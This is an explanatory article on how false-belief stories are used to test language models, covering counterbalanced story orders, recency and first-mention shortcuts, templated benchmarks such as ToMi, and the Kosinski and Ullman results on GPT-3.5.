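# Recency and first-mention shortcuts that look like false-belief tracking in language models

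## False-belief stories and the shortcuts that can answer them

Developmental psychologists designed the false-belief task to find out when children begin to reason about beliefs that differ from the facts. An experimenter tells a short story in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it while she is away. The experimenter asks where the first character will look for the object. The correct answer is the original place, because she does not know about the move. Researchers now give written versions of the task to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

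A model can name the object's original location without using any information about what the character saw. In most versions of the story, that location is also the first one mentioned, so the rule "repeat the first location" gives the right answer. Judging whether a model is following the character's belief requires distinguishing the last location mentioned, the object's current location, and the location where the character has reason to think the object is. Casual descriptions of these experiments often confuse the three.

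### The task and the reasoning behind it

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in their 1983 paper *Beliefs about beliefs*. Later writers call it the unexpected-transfer task, or the Maxi task after the boy in the story. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells a version in which Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. Maxi leaves for the playground. His mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, he should look in the blue one.

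Wimmer and Perner showed children two sketches of this kind. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to the abstract reproduced in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits. Forgetting does not explain most of the 4–6-year-olds' errors, since they had lost track of the object's first location in only about 20% of those cases.

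In the next part of the sketches, the protagonist wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Because he still believed the object was in the old place, the correct answer was that he would send the friend there and the rival to the other place, where the object really was. Children who had answered the search question correctly also got this right 85% of the time. A rule that always names one location cannot produce that pattern, because the correct location differs between the friend and the rival.

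In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the false-belief task for children with autism, and their Sally–Anne version became the standard one. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes it as a story in which Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child predicts where Sally will look when she returns, or says where Sally thinks the chocolate is. Four-year-olds tend to succeed and younger children tend to fail.

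The argument for testing false beliefs goes back to a debate about chimpanzees. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators pointed out that correctly predicting another animal's actions is not enough to show this ability. In Bloom and German's illustration, you know there is chocolate in the basket and you see someone searching for food. You can expect her to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without thinking about her mind. When a belief is true, the state of the world predicts the action as well as the belief does. The two predictions differ only when the belief is false, so psychologists took a correct answer to a false-belief question as a sign that the child represents the other person's belief as separate from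 reality.

Bloom and German think that success on the task is informative but that failure often is not. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, the "screens task", an experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box and a basket behind a screen. In front of the screen are a replica box and basket, and the experimenter puts a second marble in that box and then moves it to that basket. The hidden marble is still in its box, but three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where it is. Children can evidently have trouble setting aside a vivid present situation even when the task involves no beliefs about it.

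Success on a false-belief story is informative only if there is no easier route to the right answer, and whether language models have such a route is disputed. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) set out the positions in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* On what they call the duck-test view, behaviour that counts as evidence of belief attribution in infants and apes should count equally in a model. On the opposing view, a model cannot attribute beliefs because it lacks, for instance, a body and a social life, so its success shows that the test is flawed, perhaps because the stories contain regularities that nobody noticed. A third view is that the task is valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues endorse none of these views.

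Animal researchers have debated the same issue for decades, calling it the "logical problem". Most evidence that an animal reads minds also fits the hypothesis that it responds to regularities in what it can observe. The problem may have no general solution. It is much easier to solve when the suspected regularity is specific, such as the order in which a story mentions its places, because an experimenter can change that order without changing the character's belief.

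### An example in two versions

The following story has the structure of the classic task. In the false-belief version, the protagonist (the character whose search the question is about) misses the move:

> Mira puts her key in the drawer and a coin in the jar. She goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom moves the key from the drawer to the jar. Mira comes back in and wants her key.

In the true-belief version she sees it:

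> Mira puts her key in the drawer and a coin in the jar. She watches Tom move the key from the drawer to the jar. She goes out to the garden. Mira comes back in and wants her key.

Both versions end with the same unfinished sentence, "Mira will look for the key in the …". The drawer is the start location, where Mira put the key, and the jar is the end location, where the key is now. The correct completion is "drawer" for the false-belief story and "jar" for the true-belief story. The versions differ in Mira's informational access, meaning what she saw or heard and therefore has grounds to believe.

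Both versions use the same location words in the same order (drawer, jar, drawer, jar). The coin is there only so that the jar is mentioned as often as the drawer. Trott and colleagues built their passages the same way. In their example, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, and Anna later moves the book from the box to the basket, either in front of him or while he is out of the room.

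### How researchers get an answer from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In the most direct test, the researcher gives the model the story and the unfinished sentence, compares the probabilities of "drawer" and "jar", and counts the more probable word as the answer. If a location takes up several tokens, Trott and colleagues add up the tokens' log probabilities.

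The letters "jar" also begin "jargon", so some of the probability of the token "jar" may belong to a longer word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues correct for this by calculating the probability of the location as a complete word. They multiply the probability of the word's tokens by the total probability that a new word begins right after them, then divide by the total probability that a new word begins where the location word should start.

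Researchers often report the comparison as a single number, the log-odds of the start location against the end location:

log-odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

Positive values mean that the model finds the start location more probable, negative values mean that it finds the end location more probable, and zero means that it finds them equally probable. Suppose that after the false-belief story a model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.60 and "jar" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are −0.51 − (−1.90) = 1.39, which means the drawer is four times as probable as the jar. If the same model gives "drawer" 0.45 and "jar" 0.30 after the true-belief story, the log-odds are about 0.41.

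This imaginary model picks the drawer both times, which is right for the first story and wrong for the second, so its accuracy is no better than chance. Yet its log-odds fell by almost a full unit when Mira saw the move, as they should. A model can therefore be sensitive to what the protagonist saw and still answer wrongly because some other preference, here a general one for the drawer, outweighs that sensitivity. Accuracy alone would hide this, but reporting only the log-odds could make the model seem better at answering than it is.

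In free generation, the model continues the story or answers a question such as "Where will Mira look for the key?", and the researcher checks which location it names. This is closer to how people use these systems and to how people take the test. It also allows answers that a two-way comparison rules out, such as "the garden" or "her pocket", which the researcher must decide how to score. Trott and colleagues tried both methods on OpenAI's GPT-3, and the accuracies were about one percentage point apart. The accuracies may differ more for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because comparing two completions straight after the story leaves no room for that reasoning.

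Multiple choice is the easiest format to score because the model picks from options listed in the prompt. But the list repeats the locations after the story, so the last location mentioned before the answer is whichever option the researcher put last. An experiment on order of mention that uses this format has to vary the order of the options as well as the order in which the story mentions the locations.

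The unfinished sentence also varies. Trott and colleagues use an implicit cue that describes an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the …") and an explicit cue that names the belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the …"). Both have the same correct completion, but in later experiments, models responded to them differently. Many studies add control questions about where the object was at the beginning and where it is at the end. If a model gives the wrong location when asked where the key is, its answer about Mira is hard to interpret.

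### Rules that ignore what the protagonist saw

Each of the following rules produces an answer to the question about Mira without using the information that she was in the garden.

- First-mention rule: answer with the location word that occurs earliest in the text.
- Last-mention rule, also called a recency heuristic: answer with the location word that occurs latest in the text.
- Reality default: answer with the object's present location, whatever the protagonist knows and whichever word came last.
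- Always-start rule: answer with the place where the object was first, wherever the words for it stand in the text.

The claim is that a model's answers follow the pattern such a rule would produce, which doesn't require the model to contain the rule as an explicit instruction. The pattern may arise because a word near the beginning or end of a passage has extra influence on the prediction, or because the training text contained many Sally–Anne-type stories in which the start location was the right answer.

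In the story as it stands, the last-mention rule and the reality default agree. The final location word is "jar", and the key is in the jar. It is easy to conclude from this that they are the same thing, but a change of word order separates them. Let the sentence about Tom read:

> While she is outside, Tom moves the key to the jar from the drawer.

The event is the same, and Mira still doesn't know about it. The key is in the jar, so the reality default still gives "jar". The last location word is now "drawer", so the last-mention rule gives "drawer", which happens to be correct. Kouwenhoven and colleagues include this kind of rewording in their test set, where one character moves some keys "to the study from the hall".

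The same change works in the opening sentence. If Mira "puts a coin in the jar and her key in the drawer", the first location word is "jar", but the key starts in the drawer. The first-mention rule then gives "jar" and the always-start rule gives "drawer", whereas both rules gave the same answer with the original wording.

The original story, like the Maxi story and Sally–Anne, mentions the start location first and the end location last. In this order, the last-mention rule answers the false-belief question with "jar", which is wrong, while the first-mention rule answers "drawer" and passes. A good score on classic false-belief stories is therefore no sign of a recency shortcut, the kind usually suspected, but it is what a first-mention shortcut would produce. A model that wrongly answers "jar" may be repeating the last location word or reporting where the key is, and the classic wording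 gives no way to tell which.

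## Which story orders tell a shortcut from belief tracking

In the classic false-belief story, the order of the locations, the key's present place and Mira's ignorance of the move are tied together. To find out which of these a model's answer depends on, a researcher has to write stories that vary them separately. It is enough to change whether Mira sees the move, whether the first location word is the start or the end location, and whether the last location word is the start or the end location. Combining these options gives eight stories.

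### Eight versions of one story

The opening sentence determines which location comes first, and the wording of the move determines which comes last.

| Mira puts … | Tom moves the key … | First location word | Last location word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| her key in the drawer and a coin in the jar | from the drawer to the jar | drawer | jar |
| her key in the drawer and a coin in the jar | to the jar from the drawer | drawer | drawer |
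| a coin in the jar and her key in the drawer | from the drawer to the jar | jar | jar |
| a coin in the jar and her key in the drawer | to the jar from the drawer | jar | drawer |

Each row gives a false-belief story, with "drawer" as the correct completion, and a true-belief story, with "jar". The bottom row, for example, gives this false-belief story:

> Mira puts a coin in the jar and her key in the drawer. She goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom moves the key to the jar from the drawer. Mira comes back in and wants her key.

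It also gives this true-belief story:

> Mira puts a coin in the jar and her key in the drawer. She watches Tom move the key to the jar from the drawer. She goes out to the garden. Mira comes back in and wants her key.

All eight stories still name each location twice, and the key makes the same journey in all of them.

The passages that Trott and colleagues wrote for GPT-3 follow this plan. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) reprints some of them. In one, David stores wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge, and Marta later moves the wine "out of the garage and into the fridge". In the reordered version, David takes the drink before storing the wine, and Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage". The second phrase is slightly less natural English, which could itself affect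 a model's answer. But it is equally unnatural whether or not David is watching, so the awkwardness alone doesn't indicate the right answer.

Trott and colleagues also ended each story in both ways, with the "thinks" sentence and with the one that describes an action, which doubles the number of versions to sixteen. The verb matters because "thinks" can hint that the belief is wrong. If you knew that Mira was right about the key being in the jar, you would more naturally say that she *knows* it is there. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that both people and language models lean towards the start location after "thinks". A model could learn this hint from ordinary text and answer "drawer" whenever the verb appears, whatever Mira saw.

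### What each rule would score

The next table gives each rule's accuracy on three sets of stories: the classic false-belief story alone, false-belief and true-belief stories in the classic order, and the full set with every order.

| Rule | Classic false-belief story | Both kinds of story, classic order | Full crossed set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-mention rule | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Last-mention rule | 0% | 50% | 50% |
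| Reality default | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always-start rule | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Start location after "thinks", otherwise end location | 100% with "thinks", 0% without | 50% | 50% |
| Random guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| End location if Mira "watches" the move, otherwise start location | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Where the key was when Mira left | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Where Mira has grounds to believe the key is | 100% | 100% | 100% |

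The 50% figures follow from pairing each false-belief story with the true-belief story that has the same order of locations and the same final sentence. A rule that uses only the order of the words, the key's present location or the verb "thinks" gets the same input from both stories, so it answers "drawer" with the same probability, *p*, in both. "Drawer" is right in the false-belief story and wrong in the true-belief story, so the expected accuracy over the pair is (*p* + (1 − *p*))/2, or 50%, whatever *p* is. The same is true of rules that combine these cues, such as "take the first location unless the final sentence contains *thinks*".

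If a test set contains only false-belief stories, a model can score well on it by using a shortcut. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give an example with colours instead of locations. Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 28% of these right, well below the 50% it would get by choosing at random between the two colours, because it tended to name the real one. When the text mentioned only one colour, the same model scored 94%. It could get those answers right by repeating that colour, so the 94% was no better evidence of belief tracking than the 28%.

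Although the shortcuts already score 50% on pairs in the classic order, one reason to vary the order is that wording can drift. Suppose a researcher writes each story in whatever way reads best, and the false-belief stories happen to end on "drawer" while the true-belief stories end on "jar". The last-mention rule then scores 100%, even though the researcher has both kinds of story and more than one order, because the order predicts the answer. Counterbalancing prevents this by using each order equally often with each kind of story.

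Even when the location words appear in the same order in every story, their distances from the answer can differ between the true-belief and false-belief versions. In the true-belief story, the sentence "She goes out to the garden" comes between the move and the question, while in the false-belief story it comes before the move. A preference based on the order of the location words may therefore be stronger in one story than in the other.

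A model that ignores belief might still choose the first-mentioned location in 80% of false-belief stories and 60% of true-belief stories. In the classic order, where the drawer comes first, it would be right on 80% of false-belief stories and 40% of true-belief stories. Its average of 60% could be mistaken for weak belief tracking. When the jar comes first, the same model would be right on 20% of false-belief stories and 60% of true-belief stories, for an average of 40%. Across both orders it would average 50%, as expected without belief tracking.

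### Estimating belief use and recency from the scores

Researchers can also use crossed stories to estimate how much a model relies on the last-mentioned location. The usual measure is the order gap, which is accuracy when that location is the right answer minus accuracy when it is the wrong one.

Suppose a model answers a share *b* of the stories from Mira's belief and a share *r* by the last-mention rule, and guesses evenly between the two locations on the rest. When the last-mentioned location is right, the belief answers and the recency answers are all correct, along with half of the guesses:

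accuracy = b + r + (1 − b − r)/2 = (1 + b + r)/2

When the last-mentioned location is wrong, the recency answers are all wrong too:

accuracy = b + (1 − b − r)/2 = (1 + b − r)/2

The average of the two lines is (1 + b)/2, so mean accuracy determines b, the weight on belief. The difference in accuracy between the two story orders is r, the weight on the last mention.

For example, a model with a mean accuracy of 0.80 and an order gap of 0.30 is right 95% of the time when the last-mentioned location is correct and 65% of the time when it isn't. The weight on belief is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6, the weight on the last mention is 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is guessing.

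The formula for the mean does not contain *r*, so a model that scores 80% in both orders has the same average as one that scores 100% in one and 60% in the other, although the second has a strong recency bias. Balancing the orders keeps that bias from raising the average, but it also hides the bias unless the researcher reports accuracy separately for each order. Steele and colleagues do this, and they treat a large gap between the orders as a sign of recency. One of their 3-billion-parameter models had a respectable mean of 0.87 but a gap of 0.28, which is about as large as the gap can be at that mean and implies that nearly all of the model's errors came in one order.

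Averaging across different wordings of the final sentence can hide as much. Rivière and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly published model, was right on 68% of false-belief stories with "thinks" and 30% without it, averaged over its first stage of training. The combined figure of 49% looks like guessing, but the model usually chose the right answer with "thinks" and the wrong one without it.

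The crossed set keeps the estimate of recency separate from the other shortcuts. Let *f*, *s* and *e* be the shares of stories that a model answers by the first-mention rule, the always-start rule and the reality default. In the crossed set, each of these rules is right half the time when the last-mentioned location is correct and half the time when it is wrong, so they cancel out and the order gap is still *r*. In the classic order alone, the last-mentioned location is correct only in the true-belief story. The gap between the two stories is then

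r + e − f − s

and there is no way to recover the separate terms. A gap of zero could come from a model that uses no shortcuts, or from one whose preference for the last location happens to balance its preference for the first.

These estimates assume that the weights are the same in all eight stories, that every belief-based answer is correct, that guesses are split evenly, and that each answer comes from only one source. These are strong assumptions, and real models may violate all of them. The figures in the example (95% in one order, 65% in the other) fit other explanations just as well.

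One alternative is that both influences affect the model's answer in every story. Suppose Mira's informational access adds 1.78 to the log-odds of the correct location over the wrong one, and the last location word adds or subtracts 1.16, depending on the story order. The probability of the correct location is then 95% in one order and 65% in the other. A model that answers with these probabilities never relies on recency alone, so it would be misleading to say that it answers 30% of the stories by a recency rule.

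Alternatively, the model may behave differently with true and false beliefs. Suppose it gets every true-belief story right, but on false-belief stories it is right 90% of the time when "drawer" comes last and 30% when "jar" comes last. Averaging over both kinds again gives 95% and 65%, yet this model fails most false-belief stories that end with the jar, including the classic one. Accuracy in each of the eight versions would reveal this pattern, while mean accuracy and the order gap, though useful summaries, would not.

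The weight *b* covers anything that leads to the right answer in both story orders, whether or not the model represents Mira's belief.

### What balanced orders leave open

The text has to indicate whether Mira saw the move, and a model can use that wording as a shortcut. In Trott and colleagues' example passages, the protagonist "watches" the move in the true-belief version, and the move happens "while he is away" in the false-belief version. A model could score 100% on the crossed set by learning to prefer the end location after "watches" and the start location after "while he is away", without connecting either phrase to what anyone knows.

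*False-Belief Tasks*, a short note on designing these stimuli, sets a strict standard: an item that a shortcut can solve is no evidence of belief tracking. Taken literally, the standard rules out almost every story, because some rule about wording will always fit a finite set of texts. It works better as advice to remove the particular shortcuts that a model is likely to have learned. To break the link with "watches", for instance, a researcher can have Mira watch something irrelevant:

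> She watches Tom feed the cat. She goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom moves the key from the drawer to the jar.

The correct answer is still "drawer". Conversely, Mira can be away and still learn about the move:

> She goes out to the garden. While she is outside, Tom moves the key from the drawer to the jar. She sees him do it through the window.

Now the correct answer is "jar". Neither phrase predicts the answer any longer.

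Another remedy is to keep the story unchanged and ask where Tom will look. He moved the key, so the answer should be the jar in every version. A rule that gives the start location whenever the story includes "while she is outside" produces "drawer" for Tom as well as for Mira. Rivière and colleagues ran this control with the wine story and its companions. When the protagonist had missed the move, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 leaned further towards the start location for the character who had moved the object. The protagonist's ignorance evidently affected answers about a character who knew where the object was.

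The rule "where the key was when Mira left" is harder to tell from belief tracking, because it gives the right answer in all eight stories without representing what Mira believes. Developmental psychologists have argued about similar rules in infants. *Belief attribution in deaf and hearing infants* describes a 2005 proposal by Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman that infants may rely on associations or behavioural rules linking what a person perceived to where she searches, without attributing any mental state to her. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, similarly attribute infants' early success to implicit knowledge of "lawful regularities".

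In some stories, the departure rule and Mira's belief can give different locations for the key. If Tom quietly moves the key from the drawer to the jar behind her back while she is still in the room, it is in the jar when she leaves, but she still has reason to believe it is in the drawer. If Tom instead moves it after she leaves and telephones her in the garden to tell her, she has reason to believe it is in the jar, even though it was in the drawer when she left.

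Someone who doubts that the model tracks beliefs can revise the rule to "the last place where Mira saw the key or heard that it was", which handles the turned back and the telephone call. But each such revision brings the rule closer to how a person works out Mira's belief. After enough revisions, it is unclear whether the rule and belief tracking are still different hypotheses, at least for stories about where objects are.

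A model may also answer with the place where an object is usually kept. In an example from *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. A model that always answers "kitchen" scores 100% on the false-belief story and 0% on its true-belief partner, so it averages 50% across the pair. To tell this preference from the always-start rule, a researcher also has to swap the two places, so that the fork starts in the bedroom. In Mira's story, the key would start in the jar and move to the drawer.

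Hu and colleagues point out that these additions make a story test more abilities at once. A model that fails the window story may have missed that Mira could see through the glass, which is not clearly a failure of belief attribution. They also note that details carry more weight in writing than in an acted scene. Someone watching a puppet show can ignore the coin, but readers tend to assume that a writer mentioned it for a reason. They recommend adding control conditions for these extra demands and comparing models with measured human performance instead of assuming that people get everything right.

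### What would count as tracking a belief

A perfect score on a well-designed set would not settle the debate, because researchers disagree about what they are testing for. Hu and colleagues separate whether a model gives the answers that people give from whether it reaches them by the same computation, two questions that the phrase "has theory of mind" tends to blur. In their notation, people observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* by a function *f*, and a model infers *M′* from the same action by a function *f′*. Matching behaviour means that *M* = *M′*, and matching computation means that *f* = *f′*.

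Some researchers mean the still stronger claim that the shared computation works like a theory. On this account, people have an internal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they run it in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from the actions they see. A language model that does the same would also match people's computation and answers, but matching their answers doesn't imply that it shares their computation or that the computation works like a theory.

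Their illustration is the mirror test. Experimenters put a red mark on a child's or an animal's forehead and check whether it touches its forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that children pass the same way. A language model might likewise pass a false-belief test in a way that has no bearing on how people pass it.

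Rising scores are open to the same doubt. Hu and colleagues imagine a program that adds every multiplication problem it gets wrong to a table, along with the right answer. Its score improves steadily, but it never learns to multiply. Similarly, if developers train a model on the false-belief stories that its predecessor failed, its score may rise without the model learning to track beliefs. Publishing all eight versions of Mira's story would make them available for such training.

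Hu and colleagues think evaluations should test the computation behind a model's answers. They favour tests that keep the same principle but change the situation. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then have to predict what the figure will do when the shorter route is through a hole in a barrier. Hu and colleagues also suggest that much of the published disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Most positive claims rest on models matching human answers, and most negative ones on altered stories meant to show that models reach their answers differently from humans, so both could be correct.

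The three positions that Trott and colleagues describe differ on how much any test score could prove. On the duck-test view, which relies on behaviour, belief tracking can come in degrees, so a model that does worse than people may have a less developed form of it. They call the opposing view axiomatic rejection and observe that, under it, no behavioural experiment could ever settle the question.

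Those who hold that the test is valid for people but not for models treat the underlying process as decisive, which at least means that evidence could affect the dispute. But they then have to specify how similar two processes must be to count as the same. Trott and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that a loose standard includes things that clearly have no mind, while a strict one excludes minds merely because they are built differently from ours. Researchers might also discover that people and models share a process that is simpler than anyone supposed. They would then have to decide whether to call it belief attribution in both cases or "submentalizing", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for general-purpose processing that produces the same behaviour.

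The "logical problem" of animal research depends on the same distinction between an answer and how it is reached. *Snipping or Editing?*, an article on the chimpanzee debate, presents two rival hypotheses as described by the philosopher Elliott Sober. On the mindreading hypothesis, a subordinate chimpanzee forms beliefs about what a dominant one is doing, then beliefs about what the dominant has in mind, and then acts. The behaviour-reading hypothesis omits the middle step. Similarly, a model might go from the events in Mira's story to a representation of her belief and then to "drawer", or directly from the events to "drawer", and the two routes could give the same answer in every story anyone writes.

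The philosopher Halina argues in *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals* that the logical problem is a version of a general sceptical puzzle about theories that refer to things we cannot observe, and that comparative psychologists can have evidence of mindreading without solving it. Trott and colleagues take from her work the practical proposal that experimenters should vary the observable signs of a mental state as widely as they can. If an animal responds the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier, it is grouping them by what they have in common, which is that the other individual can't see.

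Under the proposal, Mira should miss the move in some stories because she is in the garden, asleep, blindfolded or facing the wall. In other stories, she should learn about it by watching, by telephone, from a note or through the window. Each situation should appear with every order of the locations. A model that uses a list of phrases needs a separate entry for each situation and should fail on any that isn't listed.

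This would be stronger evidence than the eight versions alone, though models train on so much text that it is hard to be sure any situation is new to them. It would also leave a disagreement about terms unresolved. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* points out that participants in the animal debate have no agreed criteria for saying that an animal *represents* seeing rather than the direction of another's gaze. Similarly, two researchers could agree on how a model would answer every possible story about Mira and still disagree about whether it represents what she believes.

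## Early benchmarks and small changes to familiar stories

Before large language models, the neural networks that researchers tested on false-belief stories learned only from the examples they were given. To produce enough examples, researchers wrote a few templates and had a program fill in thousands of copies with different names, objects and containers. Every copy of a template has its sentences in the same order, so a network can learn that order without learning anything about beliefs.

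### Stories generated from templates

In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) tested a memory network, a model that stores each sentence of a story separately and weights the sentences by how well they match the question. In their false-belief story, Sally places milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and Sally comes back. In the true-belief story, Sally doesn't leave. The question is where Sally searched for the milk. Both stories mention the pantry first and the fridge last.

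Some networks were trained on stories that stated Sally's belief outright, as in "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry". They passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test, so the first test alone would have made them look successful. Grant and colleagues think these networks had learned to find the sentence containing both Sally and a container, and to answer with that container. That sentence stated her belief in the training stories, but in the test stories it describes her putting the milk in the pantry, so the answer is always the pantry. The shortcut depends on Sally's name rather than on position, but in these stories it gives the same answers as the first-mention rule and the always-start rule.

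Networks trained on both kinds of test story did little better, with a median accuracy of about 55% on each. Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character and told it which sentences each character had witnessed. With the most varied training, this version answered nearly every question correctly. But the last-mention rule scores 100% when applied to what Sally witnessed, because her memory of the false-belief story mentions only the pantry and her memory of the true-belief story ends with the fridge. Applying the rule this way is close to how a person would work out Sally's belief, but a person would also have to work out what she saw, which the researchers had given the network.

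Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, added a story in which Sally misses the move but returns after Anne has gone and sees where the milk is. Anne doesn't know this, so she has a false belief about Sally's belief. They also asked four questions about each story. These are the correct answers:

| Question | Sally stays | Sally misses the move | Sally misses the move, then returns |
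| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | start | start | start |
| Where is the milk really? | end | end | end |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | end | start | end |
| Where does Anne think Sally searches for it? | end | start | start |

Always answering with the start location is right in six of the twelve cells, and so is always answering with the end location. A rule that depends only on the question, with "start" as the answer to the questions about the beginning and about Anne and "end" as the answer to the other two, is right in ten cells, or 83%.

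The memory network averaged 82% on the harder of the two datasets, which strings several episodes together. It did not follow the question-only rule exactly, but its average was no better than the rule's, and it correctly answered where Sally would look after missing the move only 17% of the time. Earlier episodes caused part of the difficulty. In the researchers' comparison, accuracy on that question rose from 5% to 98% when they cut the network's memory from fifty sentences to ten, which left room for two episodes at most.

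The templates also differ in wording. Nobody leaves the kitchen in the true-belief story, so the word "exited" separates it from the other two. That is enough to answer the question about Anne, as the bottom row of the table shows, but not the question about Sally, which has different answers in the two stories with an exit. *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) examined how the network weighted the stored sentences. The network answered the question about Anne well, and its weights for that question went to sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen" and varied with the type of story. It failed on the question about Sally, which people find easier, and its weights there hardly varied.

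Nematzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the answer key so that the question about Sally had the same answer in both stories with an exit, even though that answer is wrong for one of them. Median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network could learn the incorrect key more easily than the correct one because the incorrect key matched a distinction in the wording.

Length is an even simpler cue. The three templates have four, five and seven sentences. For stories with a single episode, a model can get all twelve answers right by counting the sentences and checking which question comes at the end. Four different networks scored 100% on such stories. When the researchers inserted unrelated sentences at random during testing, the scores fell to between 88% and 96%, although the insertions did not change what any character believed.

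The two studies also differ on what a returning character knows. In the story by Grant and colleagues, Sally still has a false belief after she comes back to the kitchen, so she searches the pantry. Nematzadeh and colleagues assume, without saying so in the stories, that all containers are transparent, so anyone who enters the room learns where the milk is. A network can learn either convention from the answer key, so a high score may partly reflect having learned the convention.

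### What ToMi shuffled and what it left in place

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, a dataset whose generator shuffles events to address the weaknesses of fixed templates. In the simplest case, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, and the generator puts these two sentences in random order. Sally sees the move only if it comes before her exit. Both versions contain the same sentences, so a model cannot use the word "exited" or the number of sentences to tell whether Sally saw the move.

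The program also randomises who enters first and which character moves the object, and it sometimes adds another departure or return. It can insert up to two sentences about a third character who comes and goes, and up to two irrelevant statements such as "Anne hates the pantry". It discards extra stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

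The program does not shuffle the order of the containers. In the main story, the object's location always appears before the sentence in which Anne moves it "from" that container "to" another, so the start location comes first and the end location last, whatever Sally has seen. Only an irrelevant statement that names a container can change this order, and the program adds such statements regardless of what anyone believes.

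ToMi removes two shortcuts that a network could have used on the earlier templates, but the first-mention rule still gives almost the same answers as the always-start rule, and the last-mention rule almost the same answers as the reality default. Because the story types are balanced, none of these four rules does well on its own.

### Changing the right answer in a familiar story

Large language models did not need training on templates, so researchers could test them by giving them a story. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which he first posted in February 2023 and later revised heavily. In one of his stories, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%, both after "John thinks that the cat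 is in the" and in a sentence about where John would look. Kosinski concluded from such results that current models did about as well as nine-year-olds.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reran the story on GPT-3.5 with four separate changes. With each change, the correct answer is the box, where the cat is now. The table shows the probability of the start location, which is the correct answer only in the top row.

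| Change to the story | "thinks that the cat is in the …" | "will look for the cat in the …" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The failures with transparent containers persisted when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. They also occurred with opaque containers when the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

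The story's wording rules out a first-mention rule, even though these answers look like the result of one. In all five versions, the opening sentence mentions the box before the basket (a glass chest in the transparent version), and the last location word is also "box". GPT-3.5 passed the original story and failed all four alterations, the reverse of what a model would do if it followed the first-mention rule, the last-mention rule or the reality default.

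Word frequency is another possible explanation, because the original story mentions the basket three times and the box only twice. But in the version with the phone call, Mark's message adds a third mention of the box, and the probability of the basket after "thinks" stayed at 97%.

The always-start rule fits the left-hand column well, and so does recall of the template. A model trained on many Sally–Anne stories may have learned how they end and may give that ending to any similar story. Ullman suspects something of this kind, a fixation on "looking for the item where it isn't". The always-start rule should give the start location in any story in which an object moves, while recall should have less effect as the story becomes less like Sally–Anne. Ullman's versions all keep the familiar plot, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Later experiments with a story generator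 called StorySim provide the necessary comparison with stories that have a different plot.

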